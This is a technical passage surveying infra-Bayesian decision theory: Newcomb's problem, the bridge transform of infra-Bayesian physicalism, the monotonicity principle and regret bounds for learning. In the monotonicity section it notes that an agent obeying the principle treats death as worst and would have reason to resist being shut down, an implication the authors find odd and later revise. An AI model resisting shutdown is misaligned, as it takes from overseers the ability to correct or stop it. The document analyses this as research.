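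Transparent boxes are harder to handle. Suppose one policy is "take only the 10 if it is there, otherwise take the 1" and another is "always take everything". A candidate with the 10 in place gives the first policy 10 and sends the second to Nirvana. A candidate without the 10 gives both policies 1, because the agent never sees the 10 and so cannot contradict the forecast of what it would do on seeing it. Both policies therefore guarantee only 1, although the first would really get 10.

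If the predictor sometimes puts the 10 in by mistake, an agent with the first policy has a small chance of contradicting the forecast. With a mistake rate of 1%, a Nirvana worth 11 raises the agent's worst case only from 1 to 1.1. The original version of the theory used an infinite reward for Nirvana, which would rule the candidate out completely. For a perfect predictor with transparent boxes, even an infinite reward doesn't help, so the agent's belief has to depend directly on its whole policy. Infra-Bayesians call such a belief acausal. They call a belief pseudocausal if contradictions in the actions the agent actually takes are enough to rule candidates out, as they are with the opaque box.

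### Whether Nirvana is a trick

A critic can object that Nirvana doesn't exist and serves only to produce the desired answer. An optimistic agent would try to reach it by proving the predictor wrong. Appel later offered a derivation meant to make Nirvana look less like a hack.

The derivation starts from a belief about complete histories, in which the agent's own act is one of the things that happen. Newcomb's problem allows only two histories, "one-boxing, 10" and "two-boxing, 1", and the credal set contains every distribution over them. Let $t$ be the probability of the first. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes all the histories in which it does something else, and it doesn't divide by the probability of what remains. This is the infra-Bayesian update before normalisation, with no loss on the excluded branches. It gives

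$$\max_t\; t\cdot\tfrac1{11}=\tfrac1{11}\ \text{for one-boxing},\qquad \max_t\;(1-t)\cdot\tfrac{10}{11}=\tfrac{10}{11}\ \text{for two-boxing}.$$

These are the same guaranteed losses as with Nirvana. Deleted mass adds no loss, so deleting it has the same effect as sending the agent to a perfect outcome with that probability, without having to add an imaginary reward.

Dividing, as Bayes' rule does, gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem but goes wrong in what Appel calls the cosmic ray problem. Suppose an agent can go left, with a loss of 0.5, or right, with a loss of 0. It is almost sure that it will go left, and it thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case the loss would be 1. Its belief is a single distribution that gives "left" a probability of 0.999 and "damaged, right" a probability of 0.001.

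If the agent conditions in the ordinary way, going right has an expected loss of 1. The agent therefore goes left, which confirms its belief, and it never discovers that going right is harmless. Without the division, going right has a loss of only 0.001 and going left has a loss of about 0.5, so the agent goes right. An agent that evaluates acts this way tends to do whatever it is confident it won't do. Some other decision theories for self-referential agents have the same feature. In modal decision theory, for example, an agent takes an action if it finds a proof that it won't take it.

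This tendency is dangerous if the agent's belief about itself is too narrow. Suppose going right actually has a loss of 1, but the agent is certain it will go left. Deleting every history in which it goes left leaves nothing, so going right gets a loss of 0 and the agent goes right. To avoid this, its credal set must also include distributions under which it goes right and incurs the loss. Going right then has an upper expected loss of 1. So the derivation works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, which a single probability distribution can't express.

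This makes Nirvana less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that every rational agent must treat deleted histories as having no loss. The main support for the rule is that it gives sensible results in cases like these. Kosoy told Filan that the resulting behaviour is roughly equivalent to functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

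### An agent inside the world it describes

Newcomb's predictor is still outside the agent and supplies its observations. A framework that separates agent and environment by a fixed boundary is called Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind and matter. A real agent, however, is a physical object that someone built and may switch off, and its observations are events in the same universe as everything else.

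A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations. The laws of physics alone can't do this, because they describe fields and particles, not the pixels of a particular camera. The agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate between the two, and these may be far more complicated than the laws.

In Kosoy's example, a towel thrown over the agent's camera turns every pixel black. One hypothesis is that physics is normal until this happens, and then a fundamental constant changes. A physicist would reject this at once, but an agent that favours short hypotheses gives it a fairly high probability, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's input. An agent that described the world in physical terms would find the same hypothesis improbable, because it would need a long description of the camera and its pixels. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian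 Physicalism*, a post on a revised version of the theory, calls this the problem of privilege.

A defender of the Cartesian view can answer that the bridge rules add only a fixed amount of length, so the earlier bound on forecasting penalties limits the harm to the agent. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's losses can grow much faster than its forecasting penalty. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right string of $n$ bits may need about $2^n$ attempts, so a string that takes only 20 bits to describe can take about a million attempts to find.

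In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel try to do without the boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent describes the universe from outside, in whatever terms suit the physics, and then works out where in that universe its own program is running.

### Beliefs about computations and physics

A physicalist hypothesis covers two kinds of fact. The first is what programs output. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. If the list contains only the calculation of 7 × 9, one computational universe assigns it 63 and another assigns it 42. The first is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation may not know that. Some programs never finish, and the agent can assign them any output, because nothing it observes will contradict the assignment.

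The second kind is the state of the physical world over all time. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of computational universes and $\Phi$ the set of physical histories. A hypothesis is a homogeneous ultradistribution $\Theta$ on pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ in $\Gamma$ and $x$ in $\Phi$. A hypothesis can link the two. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen equals the program's output in every pair with positive mass. Each hypothesis may use its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world in atoms and another in everyday objects.

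The agent cares about which programs the world runs, but $\Theta$ doesn't specify this directly. Under Kosoy's counterfactual criterion, the world is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Otherwise, nothing in the world shows that the program is running.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform formalizes this criterion. It adds to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that can't be distinguished from the true one based on the physical world. The world runs a program if the program's output is the same in every universe in $\alpha$; otherwise, it runs the program only partly or not at all.

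A contribution $\theta$ on triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It has mass only on triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
2. For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, the contribution $\theta_s$ belongs to $\Theta$, where
$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\;\sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x).$$

The formula replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$, deletes any mass where $s(y)$ is outside $\alpha$, and then drops $\alpha$. The second condition therefore means that if we replace the true computational universe with any other in $\alpha$, the result must still fit the original hypothesis.

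The smallest example has one program, with output 0 or 1, so $\Gamma=\{0,1\}$. The program is running if $\alpha$ contains only the true output, and it isn't running if $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. If a screen shows the output and the agent knows nothing else, $\Theta$ consists of all contributions on the two pairs (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 1).

$\theta$ cannot have any mass on "output 0, not running, screen shows 0". If $s$ sends everything to 1, that mass moves to the pair (1, screen shows 0), which $\Theta$ excludes. Mass on "output 0, running, screen shows 0" causes no trouble, because the same $s$ moves it outside $\alpha=\{0\}$ and the formula deletes it. The program is therefore certainly running.

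Now suppose the screen is blank whatever the program outputs. Exchanging the outputs always gives a pair that $\Theta$ allows, so the program might not be running. But the transform also allows contributions in which it is running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might reveal a detail that depends on the program.

An unreliable screen gives a result between these two. Let it be lit or dark, with the following probabilities:

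| | Screen lit | Screen dark |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Output 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The mass that $\theta$ gives to "not running, screen lit" is at most 0.2. The function that sends everything to 0 moves all of this mass to output 0, where a lit screen has a mass of at most 0.2. The function that sends everything to 1 gives a looser limit of 0.9. By the same argument, "not running, screen dark" has a mass of at most 0.1. A contribution with exactly these two masses meets both conditions, so the event "the program isn't running" has an ultraprobability of 0.3.

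In general, this ultraprobability is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, and here it is 0.7. The ultraprobability that the program *is* running is 1 in all three examples, because the transform never excludes it.

The calculation depends on Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the agent already knows that 7 × 9 = 63, every exchange of outputs leads to a pair that $\Theta$ excludes, so the program counts as running even if nobody in the agent's description has a calculator. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats it as a general principle that a hypothesis can't include the result of a calculation unless something in the world has carried it out. An agent can still use rough methods to narrow down the possible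 results without running the full calculation.

Physicalism needs sets of distributions because the transform is uninformative when the agent has an ordinary probability distribution over the output. If the screen is blank and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 0.5, the program is running under every member of the transform whose total mass is 1. For a Bayesian hypothesis, then, more or less every program is always running.

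### How a physicalist agent chooses

The agent's decision procedure is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action. If the world runs this program on a history, the agent exists and has observed that history. Kosoy explained this to Filan with an agent that may see a red room and then lift its left or right hand. The agent compares the world in which its program responds to a red room by lifting the left hand with the world in which the program responds by lifting the right. If a hypothesis gives different physical worlds in the two cases, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

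The number of copies has no meaning in this theory, and Kosoy argues that there is no good way to count them. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of an AI, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors also runs two. The theory does distinguish copies that observe different things, because they are runs of the program on different inputs.

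The loss $L(y,\alpha)$ depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the world runs. It doesn't depend on the agent's observations or directly on the physical state, so an agent can care about things it never sees. For instance, an agent that wants diamonds would assign losses according to which simulations of diamond-containing matter the world's physics runs. Kosoy and Appel sketch this case but leave it unresolved for physics that involves chance.

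To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent takes the bridge transform, deletes all mass on cases in which its program acts differently from $\pi$, and finds the upper expected loss of what is left:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in \mathrm{Br}(\Theta)}\;\sum_{(y,\alpha,x)\ \text{consistent with}\ \pi}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\,L(y,\alpha).$$

The deletion is the one that replaced Nirvana in Newcomb's problem, and homogeneous ultracontributions suit it because their missing mass counts as zero loss.

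An agent that gives prior weights to several hypotheses has to apply the bridge transform to each one before averaging them. Suppose that in one hypothesis the screen shows the program's one-bit output, and in another it shows the opposite bit. The program is running in both. If the agent first averages the two with equal weight, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the output is, so the agent loses the evidence that the program is running.

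For a program to be "consistent with $\pi$", Kosoy and Appel require it to follow $\pi$ only on real histories, those for which the world actually ran all the agent's earlier decisions. They call this definition tentative. If the program had to follow $\pi$ on every possible input, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself that someone had started with false memories, and it could never learn from experience.

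### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform never excludes the possibility that the world runs more programs. Whenever it includes a contribution, it also includes every version of it in which some of the mass moves to smaller sets $\alpha$, with more programs running. Since the agent judges by the worst case, it can never rate a state of the world as better than one in which more programs run.

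Suppose an agent can only ever have two experiences, a red room and a green room. It hates the red room so much that it would rather not exist:

| The world runs the agent in | Loss it is given | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The red room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The green room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last column gives the largest loss among the state itself and all states in which more of the two programs run. For "neither room", those states include the red room, so non-existence gets a loss of 0.9 and the agent no longer prefers it. Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing the given losses with the adjusted ones never changes the upper expectation, and they conclude that one may as well require every loss function to have this form from the start. Under this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, a loss must never fall when the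 world runs fewer programs, for fixed outputs.

The principle rules out many values that people hold. No world can be worse than nothing, so the agent can't prefer the destruction of everything to a universe full of suffering. Adding a separate world can never make things worse, however bad that world is. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never harmful. Such an agent has a reason to resist anyone who tries to shut it down.

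Kosoy and Appel give a loss function for selfish agents that obeys the principle. Each copy's loss is the loss of the worst possible continuation of its history. The agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, so it is low if even one copy does well, however many others do badly.

They found this odd and listed four possible responses. They thought the most plausible was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, because evolution never required them to be. Another was that something in the formalism is wrong. A third was that a being can never be certain that death is the end, so an apparent preference for death over suffering might be an expectation of something after death. The last was to accept the principle as it stands.

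The first and third responses explain why people seem to violate the principle, but they don't solve the designer's problem, because an AI meant to act on human preferences has to represent the judgement that some lives are worse than none, wherever that judgement comes from. Kosoy and Appel suggested that an AI that followed the principle would rarely go badly wrong, since its preferences would differ from people's mainly when every available option is terrible. They added that this needed more careful analysis.

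### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, takes the second response and changes the formalism. It calls the original construction the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative transform starts with only the maximal contributions of the liberal one, those from which no mass can move to larger sets $\alpha$ without leaving the liberal transform. In these contributions, the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. The conservative transform then adds the contributions needed to satisfy the exchange condition and to make the set a homogeneous ultracontribution again.

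Under the conservative transform, the program doesn't count as running when the screen is blank. When the screen shows the output, the program counts as running under both the conservative and liberal transforms. The agent can now assign any losses to the four states in the table of rooms, and it can prefer non-existence to the red room. A selfish agent is also no longer limited to the interests of its best-off copy.

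A drawback of the conservative transform is that an agent's upper expected loss can rise when the agent learns more and its set of distributions shrinks. This can't happen with the earlier upper expectations in this report. Suppose the screen is blank, and the agent has a loss of 1 if the world runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. While the agent knows nothing about the output, the program isn't running and the upper expected loss is 0. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the smaller set implies that the program is running, and the upper expected loss rises to 1.

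The second figure is defensible, because an agent that is part of the world can't know the output unless something has computed it. The first figure is harder to defend. The agent started with no information about how the program and the physical world are related, and the conservative transform turned this ignorance into certainty that they are unrelated, so the bound of 0 isn't a guarantee in the earlier sense. The liberal transform gives an upper expected loss of 1 both times, which is cautious but consistent. Each transform therefore gives an agent either unrestricted values or a bound that never rises as its knowledge grows, but not both.

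### Theorems and conjectures

The proofs cover a simplified setting with finitely many programs, physical states and turns. Kosoy and Appel prove the total variation formula, and also that the liberal transform always exists and that forgetting $\alpha$ gives back the original hypothesis. Moving to a more detailed description of the same world can add to the programs counted as running but never removes any. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that satisfies the exchange condition.

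A selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same guaranteed loss as a Cartesian agent would, according to one theorem, if there really is a boundary between agent and environment and the environment reacts only to the agent's actions. This ordinary case can include an agent that uses a computer, provided the other programs' outputs have no connection with the agent's own choices.

The theorem doesn't extend to predictors that simulate the agent. A selfish physicalist agent treats being simulated as no less real than any other experience, so it may count losses that occur only in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel expect that a less selfish loss function would avoid this, but they haven't proved it. So although infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem with or without Nirvana, the problem isn't fully settled in the theory's physicalist version.

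The larger claims have less support. The argument that a physicalist agent wouldn't expect physics to change when its camera goes dark depends on a prior that favours simple physical hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel didn't explicitly define such a prior. It is also unclear how objective the transform is, because a program counts as running if the agent knows its output. They suggest that the agent's knowledge is itself a physical fact that other agents could agree on, but they have no theorem showing this.

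*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that physicalism solves so many separate problems that it probably captures a "deeper truth" about agents, and speculates that advanced AI systems may come to resemble physicalist agents. But several of these problems arise because hypotheses centre on the agent's own observations, so it isn't surprising that one change addresses them together. The post says the biggest gap is the lack of a learning theory. Nobody has yet proved a bound on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns which of its hypotheses is true, or even settled on the right definition of regret for such an agent.

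## Learning which partial description holds

Nobody has a learning theory for physicalist agents, but there is one for agents with ordinary actions and observations. Such an agent may have several partial descriptions of its environment without knowing which are true. It can try to find out which descriptions hold, and aim to do about as well as an agent that knew from the start. The safe alternative is to use the union of the descriptions, but then the agent would keep the weakest bound however much it observed.

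### Regret against a description

Suppose the workshop runs for 10,000 equally weighted days, and the agent chooses between A and B each day. The agent has a narrow description, in which the component's failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.3 each day, whatever happened before, and a wide one, in which it is between 0.1 and 0.8. An agent that knew the narrow description was true would always choose A, for a guaranteed average loss of 0.3. An agent that knew only the wide one would always choose B, for a guaranteed average loss of 0.5.

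The regret of a policy $\pi$ against a description $D$ is its guaranteed loss under $D$ minus the smallest guaranteed loss that any policy has under $D$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,D)=\overline E_{D_\pi}[L]-\min_{\pi'}\overline E_{D_{\pi'}}[L],$$

where $D_\pi$ is the credal set over histories that $D$ produces under $\pi$. "Always B" has a regret of 0.2 against the narrow description and 0 against the wide one. "Always A" has a regret of 0 against the narrow one and 0.3 against the wide one.

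A policy that reacts to failures can do well under both descriptions. The agent chooses A until the number of failures exceeds half the number of days so far by more than 200, and then chooses B for good. If the narrow description is true, the chance of ever switching is below 0.0004 by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, so the average regret is below 0.0001. If only the wide description is true, the agent may stay with A too long, but by the time it switches, its total loss is at most 201 more than it would have been with B, so its average regret is at most about 0.02.

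This policy doesn't use the figure 0.3, so the same argument covers every description of the form "between 0.1 and $u$". If we replace the margin of 200 with one that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of days, the average regret against all of these descriptions goes to zero as the number of days increases.

A family of descriptions is learnable if the agent can achieve this for every member, with a policy that may depend on how long the agent will run. For discounted losses, the regret must go to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, also require that, for some $p$ below 1, the total regret over $T$ rounds grow no faster than $T^p$ for all the descriptions at once. Aryal and colleagues cite Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction to infra-Bayes learnability.

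Several descriptions can be true at once. For example, the narrow and the wide one are both true when the failure rate stays below 0.3. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against the whole family then does at least about as well as the best guarantee among the true descriptions. This makes the choice of a credal set somewhat less critical. An agent that can't decide between an upper limit of 0.3 and one of 0.8 can include both, and if the narrower one is wrong, its only loss comes from testing it.

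Studies of adversarial environments usually define regret against a different benchmark, the best fixed choice in hindsight. This benchmark can be impossible to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of multi-step problems in which such regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Comparing the agent with the best guaranteed value avoids this result but sets a lower target.

### Irreversible actions

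Some families aren't learnable under any of these definitions. Suppose the agent has to install a machine on the first day, facing either left or right. In one description, the machine works if it faces left and wrecks the workshop if it faces right. The other description reverses this. The loss is 1 every day if the workshop is wrecked and 0 if it is working.

An agent that knew which description held would have no loss. An agent that doesn't know installs the machine facing left with some probability $s$, and learns which description holds on the first evening, too late to use that information. Its regret is $1-s$ against the first description and $s$ against the second, so the larger of the two is at least a half, however long the workshop runs.

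Learning theorists call such an action a trap. Both descriptions here are exact environments, so a Bayesian agent has the same problem, and which way the machine faces depends on the agent's prior. Theorists usually rule out traps by assumption, for instance by requiring that the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that the task restarts after a fixed number of steps. Neither assumption fits an agent that can destroy itself or something it can't replace.

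A partial description can also contain a trap that doesn't show up in the regret. Suppose the component's failure rate is permanently 0.1 if the agent chooses B on the first day, and permanently 0.8 if it chooses A. This environment fits the wide description. The policy with the margin of 200 starts with A, switches to B after several hundred days, and loses about 0.5 a day from then on. Choosing B once and then A would have cut the loss to about 0.1 a day. The policy's regret against the wide description is still close to zero, because the benchmark of 0.5 is based on the worst case. The definition of learnability doesn't count the mistake of choosing A first, so the family is learnable.

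### Bandits whose arms have credal sets

The thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* derives explicit regret bounds for a setting without traps of the first kind. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms". Each arm classically has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, which Kosoy's version replaces with a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. On every round, the environment may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its pick may depend on the whole history. The agent observes the outcome and calculates its reward from a known formula.

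A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. These sets don't change between rounds, so a bad choice in one round can't reduce what the agent can guarantee in later rounds.

If there are only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are enough. The thesis is about problems with very many arms, or infinitely many, such as all the possible timings of a city's traffic lights. The agent can't try each one, so what it learns from one arm has to carry over to others. Kosoy makes four assumptions to ensure this:

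1. Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome, and not the rest of the distribution.
2. The restriction consists of linear equations.
3. These equations depend linearly on a finite list of unknown numbers, which make up the hypothesis.
4. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change faster than the outcome does.

In the traffic example, an arm is a choice of four durations, one each for the red and green lights at two junctions. The hypothesis consists of two unknown numbers, the expected trips on the side road and the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema.

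Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound", and works in cycles:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the observations haven't ruled out, which at first includes all of them.
2. Find the hypothesis in this set with the highest guaranteed reward, and select the arm that is best under it.
3. Repeat this arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set considerably.
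4. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and go back to step 2.

The agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis it picks is right, it gets at least the guaranteed reward on average. If it gets much less, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis and the agent can discard it, so its reward doesn't stay far below the guarantee for long. An agent that was also pessimistic about which hypothesis is true would have no reason to test a favourable one.

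The expected total regret over $N$ rounds is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The other symbols describe the family of hypotheses:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| $D_W$ | Number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on an arm |
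| $C$ | Difference between the largest and smallest possible reward |
| $R$ | Size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm based on the equations |
| $S$ | Sine of the shallowest angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of outcomes |

The total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, $N$, so the average regret per round shrinks, and halving it takes roughly four times as many rounds. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because the algorithm only selects arms that are best under some hypothesis.

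The parameter $S$ has no counterpart in the classical theory. With three possible outcomes, the probability distributions form a triangle, and one linear equation cuts it along a line. The worst distribution for the agent is usually at one end of that line. If the line meets a side of the triangle at a shallow angle, a small error in the line's direction moves that end a long way, so the agent needs very precise estimates to know what an arm guarantees. In many natural cases the angle does not cause this problem. For the doctor who chooses monthly treatments, $S$ is 1 and $R$ is at most 12.

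Under a further condition, the regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The condition applies to any hypothesis that guarantees at least as much reward as the true one but whose best arm isn't actually optimal. For that arm, the two hypotheses' credal sets must always be at least some distance $g$ apart, so that the agent quickly notices it has the wrong hypothesis. The bound is inversely proportional to $g$, so it is useless when hypotheses can be almost alike.

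### What any algorithm must pay

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* also gives lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Classical linear bandits are a special case of the setting, so their lower bound applies, and the regret must grow at least in proportion to $D_Z\sqrt N$. Further examples show that any regret bound in terms of these parameters must depend on $R$ and $S$. For instance, if the bound has the form $f(R)\sqrt N$, then $f$ must grow at least as fast as the cube root of $R$. Kosoy doesn't know whether the bound must also depend on $D_W$.

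The second assumption, that the restrictions are equations, excludes descriptions like "the failure rate is at most 0.3". Such descriptions cause no trouble with two acts, as the policy with the margin of 200 shows, but they can make learning very slow with infinitely many arms. Kosoy constructs a family of problems in $D$ dimensions that, in the limit, restricts the environment by a single linear inequality. The average regret over the family grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 1/3 in 4 dimensions but 0.9 in 21 dimensions, where the average regret per round would fall no faster than $N^{-0.1}$.

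Inequalities are harder to learn than equalities. If a hypothesis fixes an expected value at 0.3, an average of either 0.2 or 0.4 over many rounds refutes it. But a hypothesis that sets only an upper limit is consistent with every average below that limit, so the agent can't learn where the limit lies from a run of low outcomes.

### A test for learnability

Appel and Kosoy replace the linear assumptions with a general test. They let each description assign a convex set of distributions to every decision, and a decision can be a whole policy for a multi-step episode. Their examples are a robot that works around people, a self-driving car and a system that manages investments. In each, part of the environment follows stable probabilities, and part depends on people who may change their behaviour in response to the agent.

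The test adapts a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current forecast, which gives an expected reward $\bar r(a)$ for each decision $a$, and let $V_M$ be the best guaranteed reward under description $M$. One version of the coefficient is

$$\min_p\max_M\Bigl(V_M-E_{a\sim p}[\bar r(a)]-\lambda\,E_{a\sim p}\bigl[d^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

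The agent chooses a probability distribution $p$ over its decisions. The first two terms are its shortfall if $M$ is true and its forecast of the reward is right. The last term measures how much its observations would reveal about the difference between $M$ and the forecast, and $\lambda$ sets how this information is weighed against reward. The distance $d(\bar M(a)\to M(a))$ is zero if the forecast is in the set that $M$ allows, however large that set is. So the coefficient is small when, for every description, the agent either does well or learns something.

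The test uses a form of the coefficient that depends on an error $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the forecast may be from the descriptions under consideration. The family is learnable if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent can make good enough forecasts. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn the family.

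A family can fail this test without containing any traps. Suppose the agent faces a lock with infinitely many possible codes, each description names a different code, and trying a wrong code reveals only that it is wrong. Whatever strategy the agent uses, there is some code it has a negligible chance of trying. The agent does badly under the description that names this code and learns nothing about it, so the coefficient never shrinks.

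The forecasts come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each description has a bettor, who bets against the market's probabilities whenever they lie outside what the description allows. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose description is true profits on average from every bad forecast, but no bettor can end up with more than all the wealth, so the total error must be limited. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of the expected squared errors is at most

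$$\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

for $n$ descriptions, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 descriptions and $\delta=0.01$ this is about 12. The logarithm plays the same part here as the log 1000 that limited a Bayesian agent's forecasting penalty, but now a description only has to be true, and need not be exact.

The market needs one more bettor because a forecast can be consistent with a partial description and still be too high. Suppose a true description puts an arm's expected reward at 0.7 or more, the actual expected reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never conflicts with the description, so the bettor who backs that description has nothing to bet on. The extra bettor is a pessimist who profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast, which forces the forecast down.

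Imprecision also helps the algorithm handle infinite families of descriptions. The algorithm replaces the family with a finite list of slightly enlarged descriptions, chosen so that every original description is close to one of them. If an original description is true, the enlarged one close to it is also true. Enlarging an exact hypothesis in this way would make it a partial one.

With these tools, Appel and Kosoy improve two earlier bounds. For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, they reduce the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, which matches the classical theory. They also improve the bound for robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between finitely many states and each action leads to a credal set over the next state. Their bound on the total regret over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt T$, while the best earlier one grew as $T^{2/3}$. Cutting the average regret to a tenth takes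 about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one.

The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, though. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of the two only when the number of episodes exceeds the number of actions times the seventh power of the number of states. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes. The algorithm also isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve $\sqrt T$.

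### How little low regret can mean

Infra-Bayesians wanted guarantees for agents whose list of exact hypotheses doesn't include their actual environment. A critic can accept every theorem above and still find the guarantees weak.

Part of the complaint is that the bound is too large. One of the simplest problems that the thesis's bound covers has two outcomes, "win" and "lose", one unknown number, and rewards between −1 and 1. For this problem, Kosoy's full formula, including constants, gives a bound that stays above the largest possible regret until well past 100 million rounds. The algorithm may learn much faster, since constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

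A deeper complaint is that an agent can have low regret and still behave foolishly whenever the environment is more favourable than its descriptions require. Suppose the workshop loses 0.9 on every rainy day, whatever the agent does, and another 0.1 whenever the lights are left on overnight. Consider a policy that leaves the lights on for as long as the weather strictly alternates between dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one, and turns them off for good after the first exception.

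If the agent's only description is "any weather is possible", this policy has almost no regret. The worst case is rain every day, which gives a loss of 0.9, and the lights then go off after the first night. Alternating weather would give a loss of only 0.45 from the rain and 0.1 from the lights, so it isn't the worst case, and the agent's behaviour in it doesn't affect the guaranteed loss. But if the weather does alternate, the agent wastes 0.1 every night for ever.

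A Bayesian agent can have the same flaw. If all its hypotheses treat the days as independent, a long run of alternating days is so improbable under each of them that the light wasted during it adds almost nothing to the agent's expected loss.

Partial descriptions offer a remedy. Suppose the agent adds the description "every odd-numbered day is dry". The best guaranteed loss is then 0.45, reached when it rains on every even-numbered day. The wasteful policy has a guaranteed loss of 0.55, so its regret is 0.1, and an agent with low regret can't follow it. A Bayesian agent can't add this description because it leaves the weather on even-numbered days unspecified.

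The remedy works only if the descriptions account for most of the agent's good luck. Suppose it rains on a fraction $x$ of the even-numbered days, and the policy wastes light on exactly this sequence of weather. Its average loss is $0.45x+0.1$, which exceeds 0.45 only if $x$ is above about 0.78. If it rains less often than that, the agent gains more from the unexplained dry days than it loses by wasting light, so low regret no longer rules out the waste.

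One can reply that no sensible algorithm would behave like this. IUCB, for example, always follows the best choice under some hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, so an algorithm of that type would leave the lights on only if some such hypothesis gave it a reason to. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it implies that low regret isn't what makes the algorithm sensible, since we can tell that the lights should be off without the regret bound.

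The 2025 results address part of this criticism. They improve the rates, extend them to problems with many steps and show which families are learnable. But they keep the same benchmark, so they don't rule out the wasted light. They also don't cover which descriptions an agent of limited size should include, and the last example suggests that this choice matters more than the rate of learning.

### An agent that runs

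In a May 2026 paper for a workshop at a reinforcement learning conference, Aryal and colleagues described what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. It stores its belief as a finite list of corner points, each a weighted probability measure and an offset. These points are enough because the largest or smallest expectation over a convex set with finitely many corners occurs at a corner, and the infra-Bayesian update never creates new corners. On each round, the agent evaluates a grid of policies, some of them random, and follows the one with the highest guaranteed reward.

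The first experiment checks the code. When the belief has a single corner, the infra-Bayesian update should reduce to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues ran an infra-Bayesian agent with such a belief and an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, with the same hypotheses and random numbers. The two agents made identical choices throughout.

The second experiment uses the earlier choice between two arms whose chances of giving a reward can change every round. The agent always picks the second arm to secure an average reward of 0.4, and would do so even if the first arm had given rewards more often for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent chose it.

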